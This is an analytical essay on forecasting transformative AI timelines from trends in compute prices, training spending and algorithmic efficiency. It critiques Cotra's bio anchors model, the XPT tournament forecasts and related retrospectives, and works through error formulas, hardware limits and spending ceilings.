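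Distillation is also a reason not to use the highest rates in a forecast. A developer can distil only from a model that somebody has already trained, so it does little for whichever developer reaches a new level of capability first. Cotra's input describes the compute that this first developer would need, which nobody can measure directly because no one has trained a transformative system.

Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable working figure for training, though the true rate could be much further above it than below. There is little doubt that Cotra underestimated the rate of progress. Even a halving time of 0.75 years means progress more than two and a half times as fast, in orders of magnitude a year, as the fastest rate she gave any anchor.

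Cotra's limits on algorithmic gains also look too low. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, the gains would pass her limit for the lifetime anchor in 2024 and for the medium-horizon neural network anchor in 2026. She could reply that gains on today's tasks may not carry over to a transformative system, but she would then need some other evidence for the limits.

### Two retrospectives with different baselines

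Alexander takes most of his figures from John Crox, who in 2025 updated Tom Davidson's 2023 model. That model extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up AI research. Crox and Alexander roughly agree on past growth in effective compute, which Crox puts at about 12-fold a year and Alexander at 10.7-fold. Alexander's figure combines a factor of 3.6 for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithms. *Slowdown After 2028* finds 3.55-fold growth in the raw speed of the largest training systems between 2022 and 2026, although its endpoint was a planned data centre.

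Crox puts the forecast growth in effective compute at 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's model, while Alexander puts it at 3.6-fold for Cotra and Davidson. Cotra's inputs can produce either figure, because she expected spending to quadruple every year until 2025 and then grow by only 32% a year. With algorithms improving by 30% a year, effective compute would grow about 6.9-fold a year before 2025 and 2.3-fold a year afterwards. The average from 2020 to 2032 is 3.6-fold a year.

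The higher number may have arisen that way, or Alexander may have mistakenly reused 3.6, his figure for the measured growth in physical compute.

The share of the gap between expected and actual growth that algorithms explain depends on the baseline. If the modellers expected 3.6-fold growth and got 10.7-fold, algorithms explain about three-quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. If they expected 2.5-fold growth and got 12-fold, algorithms explain only about half, and physical compute explains the rest.

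Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were pretty close on spending and hardware. This is true of Cotra's price trend, since she assumed a halving time of 2.5 years and the best estimate is about 2. Her spending forecast did well even though her growth rate before 2025 was too high. She expected spending on the largest runs to grow fourfold a year, and it grew about 2.4-fold. If it keeps growing at that pace, her rate for the years after 2025 will be too low. That rate is supposed to hold for decades, though, so a few fast years at the start would not refute it.

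Alexander also says that both modellers ignored the length of training runs. That is unfair to Cotra, whose spending input already includes it.

He also wrongly attributes Crox's 2030 result from Davidson's model to Epoch AI's numbers alone. Crox made two changes. Replacing the original trends with Epoch AI's faster ones, by itself, brought full automation of the economy forward from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the required compute from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone gave 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, which Crox presents as "around 2030" after considering other scenarios.

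Revising the requirement moved the date further than revising the trends did. This fits the objection in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* that estimating the compute required is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The evidence for this error is weaker than the evidence about algorithms, because Crox's 2.5% is a rough guess and nobody will know the true requirement until someone builds the system.

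### What the tournament's scores can and can't settle

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. These questions cover nuclear and biological weapons, climate technology, AI benchmarks and what the institute calls other AI progress indicators. The institute does not say in this summary whether they include the three compute questions, so the scores are evidence about the forecasters in general, not about their answers on prices, spending or algorithms.

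On AI, both groups expected too little. They had given these probabilities to what eventually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

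Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, however. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The forecasters did not consistently underestimate new technology, so an analyst can't correct their forecasts by assuming faster progress in every field.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. That supports using the XPT medians instead of any one forecaster's answer, but a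 median can't remove an error that many forecasters share, such as using outdated chip prices.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecasts showed weak signs of beating the first rule but not the second. The institute points out that many of the questions favoured these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

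Simple rules are hard to beat once people agree on which trend to extend, but training costs change quickly, and in 2022 people disagreed about the trend. Suppose a forecaster that year had started from GPT-3's $4.6 million in mid-2020 and extrapolated to the end of 2024. Growth of 0.2 OOM a year, Cottier's estimate for large systems, gives $37 million, almost exactly the superforecasters' answer. Growth of 0.38 OOM a year gives about $240 million, and 0.49 gives about $740 million. All three figures are trend extrapolations, but only the last two are within a factor of two of the actual cost.

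People in a later survey also made poor forecasts about money. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task within about 15 years. Their median forecasts for AI benchmarks were mostly close. For instance, they predicted a top score of 40% on the mathematics test FrontierMath, and the actual figure was 40.7%. But they predicted a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

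Part of that miss came from an old baseline, as with the XPT's chip prices. The survey gave starting revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the right baseline gives only $19 billion. Forecasters who follow AI closely and expected it to advance quickly still underestimated how fast revenue would grow, which is a reason to be wary of low forecasts for training budgets.

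Cotra came third in the survey. She evidently judges the near future well, but most of the questions had little to do with the inputs to her model. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so the survey doesn't support one timeline over the other.

### What an admission of doubt is worth

Cotra called her hardware forecasts the ones most likely to be "knowably mistaken", but her price trend has held up much better than her algorithmic trend.

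Cotra singled out hardware, using the word "knowably", because that estimate would be easy to improve. In the same passage, which Hadshar quotes, she wrote that most of her other estimates had far more absolute uncertainty. The industry publishes detailed technical forecasts, but she had neither read them nor interviewed a hardware expert. She expected a conversation with one to change her mind.

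She was right about that. A technical adviser had told her that Nvidia's new A100 was substantially more powerful than the older V100, but she kept the V100 as her reference chip. The A100 came out almost immediately after her report and was one of the reasons for her correction in 2022. She did not change the growth rate, which has been fairly accurate.

On algorithms, she instead admitted to a lack of effort, and that estimate turned out to be her worst trend input. One case can't establish a rule, but readers can act on a statement about effort, because it identifies an estimate that rests on few sources and they can look for more. A general statement of doubt is less useful, since it doesn't indicate which way the error runs or how large it might be.

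Effort doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Cotra worked hardest on the training requirements distribution, which her critics now attack more than any other part of the model. Her admissions also didn't widen the model's range of dates. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

The most useful admission in the XPT came from the team that reported that its own price data was faulty. The team identified the mistake and how many people had made it, so a reader could replace the data without guessing how confident anyone was.

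### From a miss in 2024 to a forecast for 2050

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that feedback on accuracy in their field is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Results from the XPT support this. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. A good score on 38 mixed questions is therefore little evidence that a participant's forecasts for the century are reliable.

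Two forecasts of the same quantity by the same person are more closely connected, but how much an early miss should count against the later forecast depends on what caused it. The superforecasters' early error on chip prices came largely from old data. Their arguments about physical limits or a war over Taiwan did not depend on that data, so the miss is a reason to correct their starting value but little reason to dismiss their 2050 forecast.

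The spending error is more serious, though part of it is forgivable. One team believed that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed at around $10 million, when OpenAI was spending four to eight times as much on GPT-4 without disclosing it. If that baseline was typical, it explains more than half of the 11-fold error for 2024. But the false belief that costs had stopped rising was also a main reason for the low 2050 forecasts. An analyst who raises the starting value to $400 million but keeps the superforecasters' slow growth would still be relying on that belief.

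The superforecasters' uncertainty range needs correcting too. For 2024, the top of their range was $70 million, twice their median, but the outcome was more than 11 times their median. In orders of magnitude, the outcome was about 3.5 times as far from the median as the top of the range was. For 2050, their median was about $300 million and the top of their range about $1 billion. Stretching the distance between those two figures by the same factor raises the top to roughly $23 billion. This correction is crude because it assumes they were as overconfident about 2050 as about 2024, but the original range is no longer credible.

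Cotra's algorithmic input needs a different correction because her error was in the growth rate. The starting value wasn't a problem, since the base year is 2020 by definition. The error grows every year until her limits on algorithmic gains take effect. Correcting it means replacing the rate for all dates, including 2050. The error doesn't discredit her ceiling on spending, which rests on separate evidence.

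The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and by then the spending forecasts will be much easier to tell apart. If spending grows from Grok 4's $500 million in 2025, the largest run in 2030 would cost about $750 million at the superforecasters' growth rate, $2 billion at Cotra's, and about $40 billion at the rate Cottier and colleagues measured up to 2023.

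## How far ahead can a measured trend be trusted?

A forecaster can reasonably extend the measured fall in compute prices at a constant rate for about five to eight years. Over longer periods, the chance that the rate is wrong or will change matters more than how precisely it was measured. Growth in spending on the largest training run has to slow sooner, because at 2.5-fold a year, spending would reach 1% of US output by about 2032.

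### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average change per year), and n_t is a random shock. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, so a technology with a high K improves erratically. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks add up, whereas an ordinary trend line assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year.

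To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and extend it at the average rate of the past m years. Over a horizon of τ years, the forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, which adds K²τ to the variance of the error. The past average is also an imperfect estimate of the drift, because it contains m old shocks. Its variance is K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies that by τ². Together:

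error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

A forecaster who has to estimate K from the same data also multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of years of data. This doubles the variance with five years of data but adds only 12% with 20 years.

The two terms in the brackets are equal when τ = m. So if a forecast reaches further into the future than the data reach into the past, misjudging the rate causes more error than new shocks do.

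Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They chose past dates, fitted the drift to the five yearly changes before each one, and forecast later costs that they already knew. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond could match the errors once they allowed for this. But they chose the strength of the correlation between years to fit the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a fresh prediction would be. Forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 years, the most they could test properly.

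The test probably makes extrapolation look a little too good. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper over the whole record, such as nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time would not have known which to drop.

### Twelve quarters and 2050

Epoch AI's sales-weighted chip series is too short to give a reliable K, so it has to be estimated from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Their fitted line gives a K of about 0.28 for a technology whose cost halves every two years, which is between their values for transistors (0.24) and DRAM memory (0.38).

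The table applies the formula with K = 0.28 to Epoch AI's 12 quarters and to the 18 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues cover. The first and last of the 12 quarters are 2.75 years apart, so m is 2.75.

| Past data | Horizon | Share of variance from a misjudged rate | 90% range around the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 quarters | 5 years | 65% | 5.6 times higher or lower |
| 12 quarters | 25 years | 90% | 1,500 times higher or lower |
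| 18 years | 5 years | 22% | 3.2 times higher or lower |
| 18 years | 25 years | 58% | 35 times higher or lower |

The short series is usable, if not very good, for a five-year forecast, but almost useless for a forecast to 2050. Growth of 49% a year would multiply compute per dollar by 21,000 over 25 years, but the 90% range runs from 14-fold to 32-million-fold. Quarterly figures don't help, because in this model the average rate depends only on the first and last values.

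Epoch AI's published interval of 36% to 66% a year, extended to 2050, gives growth of between 2,200-fold and 320,000-fold. This interval is much narrower than the random walk's because it excludes the possibility that those 12 quarters were unusual. Under the random walk with K = 0.28, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 13% to 97% a year.

The long series does better, but it still can't settle the disagreement between Cotra and the XPT superforecasters. A halving time of two years means a 5,800-fold improvement by 2050. A range of 35 times either side of that figure corresponds to average halving times of 1.4 to 3.4 years, which includes Cotra's 2.5. Allowing for runs of good and bad years widens the range of halving times to 1.3 to 4.5 years, which also includes the superforecasters' 4.1.

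### Does a better forecasting rule help?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules for predicting costs on 62 technologies, again by forecasting costs they already knew. In their general version of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, while in Wright's law they do so each time cumulative production doubles. A third rule uses annual production, and the others are combinations or variants of these.

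Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The rule that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers removed it from the final comparison. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules, so a forecaster gains more from finding out how erratic chip prices are than from choosing a better rule.

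Moore's law, which is based on time, and Wright's law, which is based on production, performed similarly because they give nearly the same answer when production grows exponentially, as it usually does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws' errors also usually have the same sign and a similar size. A forecaster who gets the same result from both therefore has little more evidence than from one.

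The difference between Moore's law and Wright's law could become important for compute if spending on AI chips stops growing quickly. Under Moore's law, prices would keep falling at the same pace, while under Wright's law they would fall more slowly because cumulative production would take longer to double. Nagy and colleagues can't tell us much about which would happen, since production rarely fell much in their data.

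### How stable has the rate been?

The longest record of computing costs contains a change far larger than anything in the table above. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by an average of 55% a year. A forecast from the earlier trend for the 25 years after 1940 would have been less than a twofold gain, while 55% a year gives about 57,000-fold. The forecast would have failed despite a century of data because electronic computers replaced mechanical ones.

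The rate has also varied a lot since then. In Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the median cost of computing falls 57-fold from the 1960s to the 1970s, 12-fold from the 1970s to the 1980s and 2,300-fold from the 1980s to the 1990s, which correspond to halving times of about 1.7, 2.7 and 0.9 years. Some of the variation comes from the mix of machines in each decade, but a forecaster who extrapolated any one decade's rate would have been far off for the next.

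Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this work to 2022 for central processing units, the general-purpose chips in most computers. They found that the price of computing didn't start falling more slowly until the mid-2010s. The date of the slowdown depends on the measure, however. The time a processor takes to finish one task began improving more slowly around 2005, when clock speeds stalled, but the total work it can do at once kept improving at the old rate until about 2015 because manufacturers added more cores. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years when the trend could change, so their method can't date the changes precisely.

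AI chips kept improving quickly during this slowdown. The trend in affordable compute has continued partly because buyers switched from one kind of hardware to another, and such switches are hard to predict from the history of any single kind.

*From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching payloads into space, offers a practical way to handle a series with a break. Its central projection uses growth since 2010, the date of a break found with a statistical test, and two alternatives use growth over the past 10 and the past 30 years. A hardware forecaster can also make projections from several periods and report all the results.

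### Why hardware progress might slow, or not

Transistors can't shrink forever, and Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when this will start to matter. Epoch AI studied 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress in speed. It then extended both trends to their limits. For transistor size, the limit is about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too simple to work well.

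The median dates for these two limits are 2030 and 2033. Peak speed would then level off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second, not counting tensor cores. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra already reaches 8 × 10¹³, so the model allows only a 1.3- to 13-fold improvement.

Epoch AI translates the limit into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, which would be close to the ceiling of 10²⁴ in Cotra's model. That conversion seems to omit the chip's price. A GPU that runs at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² to 10²³ operations, so the figure is right only if the GPU costs a dollar. At $10,000, it would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. Tensor cores and shorter number formats might add one or two orders of magnitude, which still leaves a large gap. To reach Cotra's ceiling, the industry would need gains that the model excludes, such as much cheaper manufacturing or a different kind of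 chip.

Epoch AI says that the model applies only to the current type of GPU. The model leaves out three-dimensional designs, which stack layers of circuits, and assumes that designers can't use far fewer transistors per core than they have in the past. It also assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their past pace until they reach the limit, although growing research costs could slow the shrinking before then. The model's dates are therefore a reasonable guide to when the main source of past progress runs out, but they don't show that all progress will end.

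Hadshar collected several other reasons that XPT forecasters gave for expecting a slowdown. Some thought that each improvement was becoming harder to find and pointed out that prices had fallen more slowly since 2010. Some noted that chips need rare materials with competing uses, or feared a global economic decline or a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A model would have to represent these differently. Rising difficulty lowers the growth rate year after year, while a war would be closer to one very large shock, which could raise prices for a decade and then fade as factories opened elsewhere.

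Some XPT forecasters thought that progress might return to its older, faster pace. They and Cotra mentioned optical, quantum, three-dimensional and reversible computing as possible sources of faster progress, the last of which aims to use less energy by not erasing information. Cotra thought the slower recent trend was more informative about the near future and probably reflected diminishing returns. But she thought it would be a mistake to extend that trend for several times as long as it had lasted, mainly because the faster trend had held for a long time and survived several changes of hardware.

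Neither side has much evidence about the 2040s. Nobody has shown that optical or reversible chips can do AI training cheaply, but a forecaster in 1935 could have said the same about electronic computers. Cotra considered her hardware forecast "most solid and plausible out to ~2040 or so" and "substantially more murky and likely incorrect" after that. Her original median date for transformative AI was 2050, so it depended on a decade of price forecasts that she did not trust.

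### Ceilings on spending

The largest training run can't outgrow the economy that pays for it. Cotra's limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP is about $300 billion today, since US output is about $30 trillion a year. The most expensive known run, Grok 4's, cost about $500 million in 2025, so there is room for 600-fold growth. The number of years until a run reaches the ceiling is:

years = ln(600) ÷ ln(growth in spending ÷ growth in GDP)

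With spending growing 2.5-fold a year and GDP growing 3%, the answer is 7.2 years, or late 2032. Other growth rates give very different dates:

| Growth in spending a year | Ceiling reached |
|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (Epoch AI's newest figure) | 2030 |
| 2.5-fold | 2032 |
| 1.7-fold (slow case) | 2038 |
| 1.32-fold (Cotra's rate after 2025) | 2051 |

The result depends much less on the cost of today's largest run. If a developer has secretly done a run that cost ten times as much as Grok 4, the ceiling arrives only 2.6 years earlier.

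Cotra's comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme is loose, since those were government programmes that lasted years, while a training run lasts months and a company usually pays for it. If the final run remained a tenth of research compute, the cost of research compute alone would reach 1% of US output around 2030, sooner than the cost of the run itself, which would then be about $30 billion.

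The spending ceiling could also be too low. Some XPT forecasters argued that AI could increase output so much that spending would have no fixed limit. That is possible, but a forecaster who relies on it assumes that AI will transform much of the economy before anyone in the model can afford to train AI capable of doing so.

Limits on power and construction may slow spending before the money runs out. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, a nine-month training run costing $300 billion would need about $1.25 trillion of hardware, or about 36 times the capital cost of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle. If 36 such sites each drew a gigawatt, they would need the output of roughly 36 large nuclear reactors.

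Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the compute. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth more than $15 billion, has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Individual training runs could grow faster than the stock for a while by using a larger share of research compute, but raising that share from a tenth to all of it would provide only about two and a half years of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

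Even with unlimited money, developers would face a limit on the size of a training run. They have to run training steps in order, and each step takes a minimum amount of time however many chips share the work. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that, with modern GPUs, this delay caps a training run at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 6,000 times as much as Grok 4 used. If training compute grew 5-fold a year, it would reach that cap around the end of 2030. The cap is far below the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, so better algorithms or faster chips would have to close the gap.

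### Constant, slowing or a mixture?

A constant halving time of about two years for compute prices is defensible until the early 2030s. The 18-year series supports it, and the median dates for Epoch AI's limits are 2030 and 2033. After that, a mixture of scenarios is better than any single rate. The table is based on prices halving every two years until 2033 and then following one of three paths.

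| After 2033 | Gain in compute per dollar, 2025–2050 | Average halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Prices still halve every 2 years | 5,800-fold | 2 years |
| Prices halve every 4 years | 300-fold | 3 years |
| No further progress | 16-fold | 6.3 years |

The last path falls outside the formula's 90% range for the 18-year series, even when that range allows for runs of good and bad years. A forecaster who only adds error bars to a constant trend would therefore give too little weight to a physical limit.

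No source gives probabilities for these paths, so their weights must be judged. The middle path should get the most weight, since the end of smaller transistors would remove a major source of progress, but chip design and manufacturing could still improve. The last should get the least, because since 1940 computing has never gone nearly two decades without progress. For dates after 2040, each path also needs its own wide range.

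Replacing the middle path with a three-year halving time from the start would make a forecast show AI systems that need relatively little compute becoming affordable too late. Both give a gain of about 300-fold by 2050, but by 2033 the steady rate gives only 6-fold, compared with 16-fold on the middle path.

Every scenario should assume that spending growth slows. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year until 2040, a single training run would cost about $465 trillion, or 15 times current annual US output. A constant growth rate is defensible until about 2028, and perhaps until 2030 if developers put more of their compute into single runs. Growth should then fall towards the economy's growth rate, reaching it in the mid-2030s for a developer that has grown 2.5-fold a year until then.

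*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth could delay AI progress. It uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows, to forecast the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured in human working time. In this forecast, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years rather than four, because more of the required progress falls in the slow period.

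Those delays are large partly because Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms improve only as fast as developers can add compute for experiments, and that AI systems can't speed up research without extra compute. If either assumption is wrong, the delays would be shorter, but an early milestone would still be delayed less than a late one. Modeling a slowdown therefore hardly changes the forecast date for a training requirement that developers will meet before 2030, but the date for one they won't meet until the 2040s depends heavily on when growth slows and by how much.

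## Which inputs move the forecast most?

Among the trend inputs, uncertainty about algorithmic progress now has the largest effect on a compute-based forecast, followed by growth in spending and then the price of compute. When Hadshar put the XPT forecasts into two existing models in 2023, spending growth had the largest effect, mainly because the superforecasters expected so little of it. The amount of compute that training requires can matter more than all three trends, depending on how far off a forecaster thinks that amount is.

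### Putting the XPT forecasts into two models

In the first exercise, Hadshar kept Cotra's training requirements distribution and replaced her figures for prices, spending and algorithms with those of the XPT superforecasters. The table gives the probability that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by each date.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
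| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| XPT, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| XPT, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| XPT, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The spending doubling time made the most difference, followed by the price halving time. The experts' median inputs gave results similar to the superforecasters', but the experts' most aggressive inputs gave a 51% chance of transformative AI by 2050, higher than Cotra's own inputs gave.

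In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's model. She did not change its hardware trend, because the model takes the extra gain from specialised chips as an input and no XPT question covered that.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, OOM a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
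| Cost of the largest run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in spending a year | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The model draws random samples, so each result is an average of five runs. Growth in spending again mattered most, with algorithmic progress close behind. The starting cost hardly mattered, because the difference between $60 million and $35 million is only 0.23 orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's default trends cover in about four months.

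This second comparison gives Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress as 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year in its main table, but as 0.21 to 0.65 in its summary and appendix. The midpoints differ by 0.12 OOM a year, as much as Cotra's whole price trend, so a reader can't tell exactly how large a change produced the new dates. Hadshar also writes that none of the XPT ranges overlap with Epoch AI's, but the experts' algorithmic range does overlap unless Epoch AI's starts at 0.35.

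For 2070, the tables give a probability of 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts', but a list of caveats gives 35% and 46%. The first exercise also produced 35% for 2070, so Hadshar may have carried that number over by mistake. GPT-4's training cost appears as both $50 million and $43 million, which makes almost no difference to the forecast. More confusingly, the appendix supports the spending range of 34% to 91% with an estimate of 0.49 OOM a year, which is growth of about 209% and well above that range.

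Whether the superforecasters' inputs had a larger effect on Cotra's model or the Direct Approach model depends on the measure. They delayed Cotra's median by 40 years and the Direct Approach median by 29. But the probability by 2050 fell 26 percentage points in Cotra's model and 32 in the Direct Approach model. Cotra's probabilities rise slowly after 2050, so a modest loss of probability delays her median by many years. Reporting only the change in the median can therefore make an input look more important than it is.

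The superforecasters would probably reject both results. In the survey at the end of the tournament, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, but with their inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% and the Direct Approach model gives 53%. The Direct Approach model gives 76% with Epoch AI's defaults, so the superforecasters' trends account for less than a third of the gap between 76% and 3.75%. The rest must come from things the exercise held fixed, such as the training requirement and the assumption that affordable compute leads to transformative AI.

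### The gap formula

A simple formula shows why some inputs matter more than others. Suppose training requires G orders of magnitude more effective compute than a developer can afford today. If every trend stays constant, then:

years to close the gap = G ÷ (p + s + a)

Here p, s and a are the growth rates of price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency, all in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. With rates close to Cotra's, 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.11, a gap of 10 OOM closes in 10 ÷ 0.35, or about 29 years.

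The next table shows how the forecast moves as each input changes in turn. The last column repeats the calculation for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, where the gap in 2025 is 7.9 orders of magnitude. That column counts algorithmic gains from 2020 and caps them at her limit of three orders of magnitude.

| Inputs | 10 OOM, no limits | Medium-horizon anchor, algorithmic gains limited |
|---|---|---|
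| Cotra's rates | 29 years | 21 years |
| XPT price rate | 33 years | 25 years |
| XPT spending rate | 38 years | 31 years |
| XPT price and spending rates | 46 years | 45 years |
| All three XPT rates | 34 years | 45 years |
| All three XPT rates and XPT starting values | 38 years | 56 years |
| Cotra's rates, but algorithms improve threefold a year | 14 years | 20 years |

The superforecasters' three rates together delay the date by only about five years, so the simple case doesn't explain Hadshar's first result. The delay is small because the superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, which offsets much of their pessimism about prices and spending. With the limit, algorithmic progress stops helping after three orders of magnitude, and the rest of the gap closes only through changes in prices and spending, at the superforecasters' slow rates.

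The starting values add another 11 years. A budget of $35 million instead of $1 billion widens the gap by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. XPT's price-performance figure is higher than Cotra's 2020 figure, but it narrows the gap by only 0.2 orders of magnitude. Counting 56 years from 2025 gives 2081, fairly close to the 2090 that Hadshar found with the full distribution. One anchor can reasonably stand in for all six here because, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model's estimates barely change if it uses only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days.

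The bottom row matters most for judging Cotra's model. Threefold algorithmic progress halves the waiting time in the simple case, but in her model it brings this anchor forward by less than a year, because the algorithmic gains reach their limit in 2026 and the date then depends on prices and spending. Without the limit, the anchor would become affordable around 2033.

Anyone who tested the model by changing the rate of algorithmic progress, but not the limits, could therefore conclude that algorithms hardly matter. Hadshar's check fits this pattern, since the results changed little when she lengthened the XPT halving time to make it comparable with Cotra's. Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, but for an anchor like this one the correction has to include the limit.

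### Compare uncertainties in OOM a year

In the formula, all three rates enter in the same way. If R is their sum, a small change in any one of them changes the date by about:

change in years = −(G ÷ R²) × change in OOM a year

An uncertainty of 0.05 OOM a year has the same effect on the forecast whether it is in prices, spending or algorithms, but the effect of a one-year uncertainty in a doubling time depends on which input it is in.

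In the XPT, the superforecasters' range for the spending doubling time is 4.5 years wide, and their range for the algorithmic halving time is 1.9 years wide. In orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the spending range is 0.018 wide and the algorithmic range is 0.11, about six times as wide. Ranking the inputs by the width of their ranges in years would therefore wrongly put spending first.

Current evidence gives wider ranges, especially for spending. The table shows how long it takes to close a gap of 5 orders of magnitude when one input varies and the others stay at their central values. This gap is small enough to close before spending reaches its ceiling.

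| Input | Central rate, OOM a year | Plausible range | Years to close 5 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 0.15 | 0.10–0.17 | 5.2 to 4.9 |
| Spending on the largest run | 0.38 | 0.23–0.54 | 5.8 to 4.3 |
| Algorithms | 0.48 | 0.40–1.0 | 5.4 to 3.3 |

The range for GPU prices runs from a halving about every 3 years to one every 1.7 years. The range for algorithms runs from a halving every nine months to a tenfold gain each year. That is about twice as wide as the range for spending and nearly nine times as wide as the range for prices. If research could narrow each range by the same proportion, a forecaster should divide research effort among them roughly in proportion to their widths. Another year of careful work on GPU prices would change a forecast for the early 2030s by a few months at most.

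For later dates the order changes. Once spending reaches its ceiling, disagreement about its current growth rate no longer matters much. After the early 2030s, the price trend could be anything from 0.15 OOM a year to zero, a difference of more than 2 OOM over 15 years.

In the Direct Approach exercise, going by the midpoints of the ranges, the superforecasters' algorithmic rate was about 0.28 OOM a year below Epoch AI's, and their spending rate was 0.17 below. Under the formula, replacing the algorithmic rate should have moved the date more, but Hadshar found that replacing the spending rate had a slightly larger effect. A limit on algorithmic gains, like the one in Cotra's model, would explain this.

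### Does the training requirement outweigh the trends?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Hadshar's first comparison, objected that it left out the most important input, the training requirements distribution. He gets a median of around 2030 when he replaces Cotra's distribution with one he finds reasonable and keeps all her other inputs. A distribution more extreme than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. He therefore saw the exercise with the XPT inputs as practice for the harder job of estimating training requirements.

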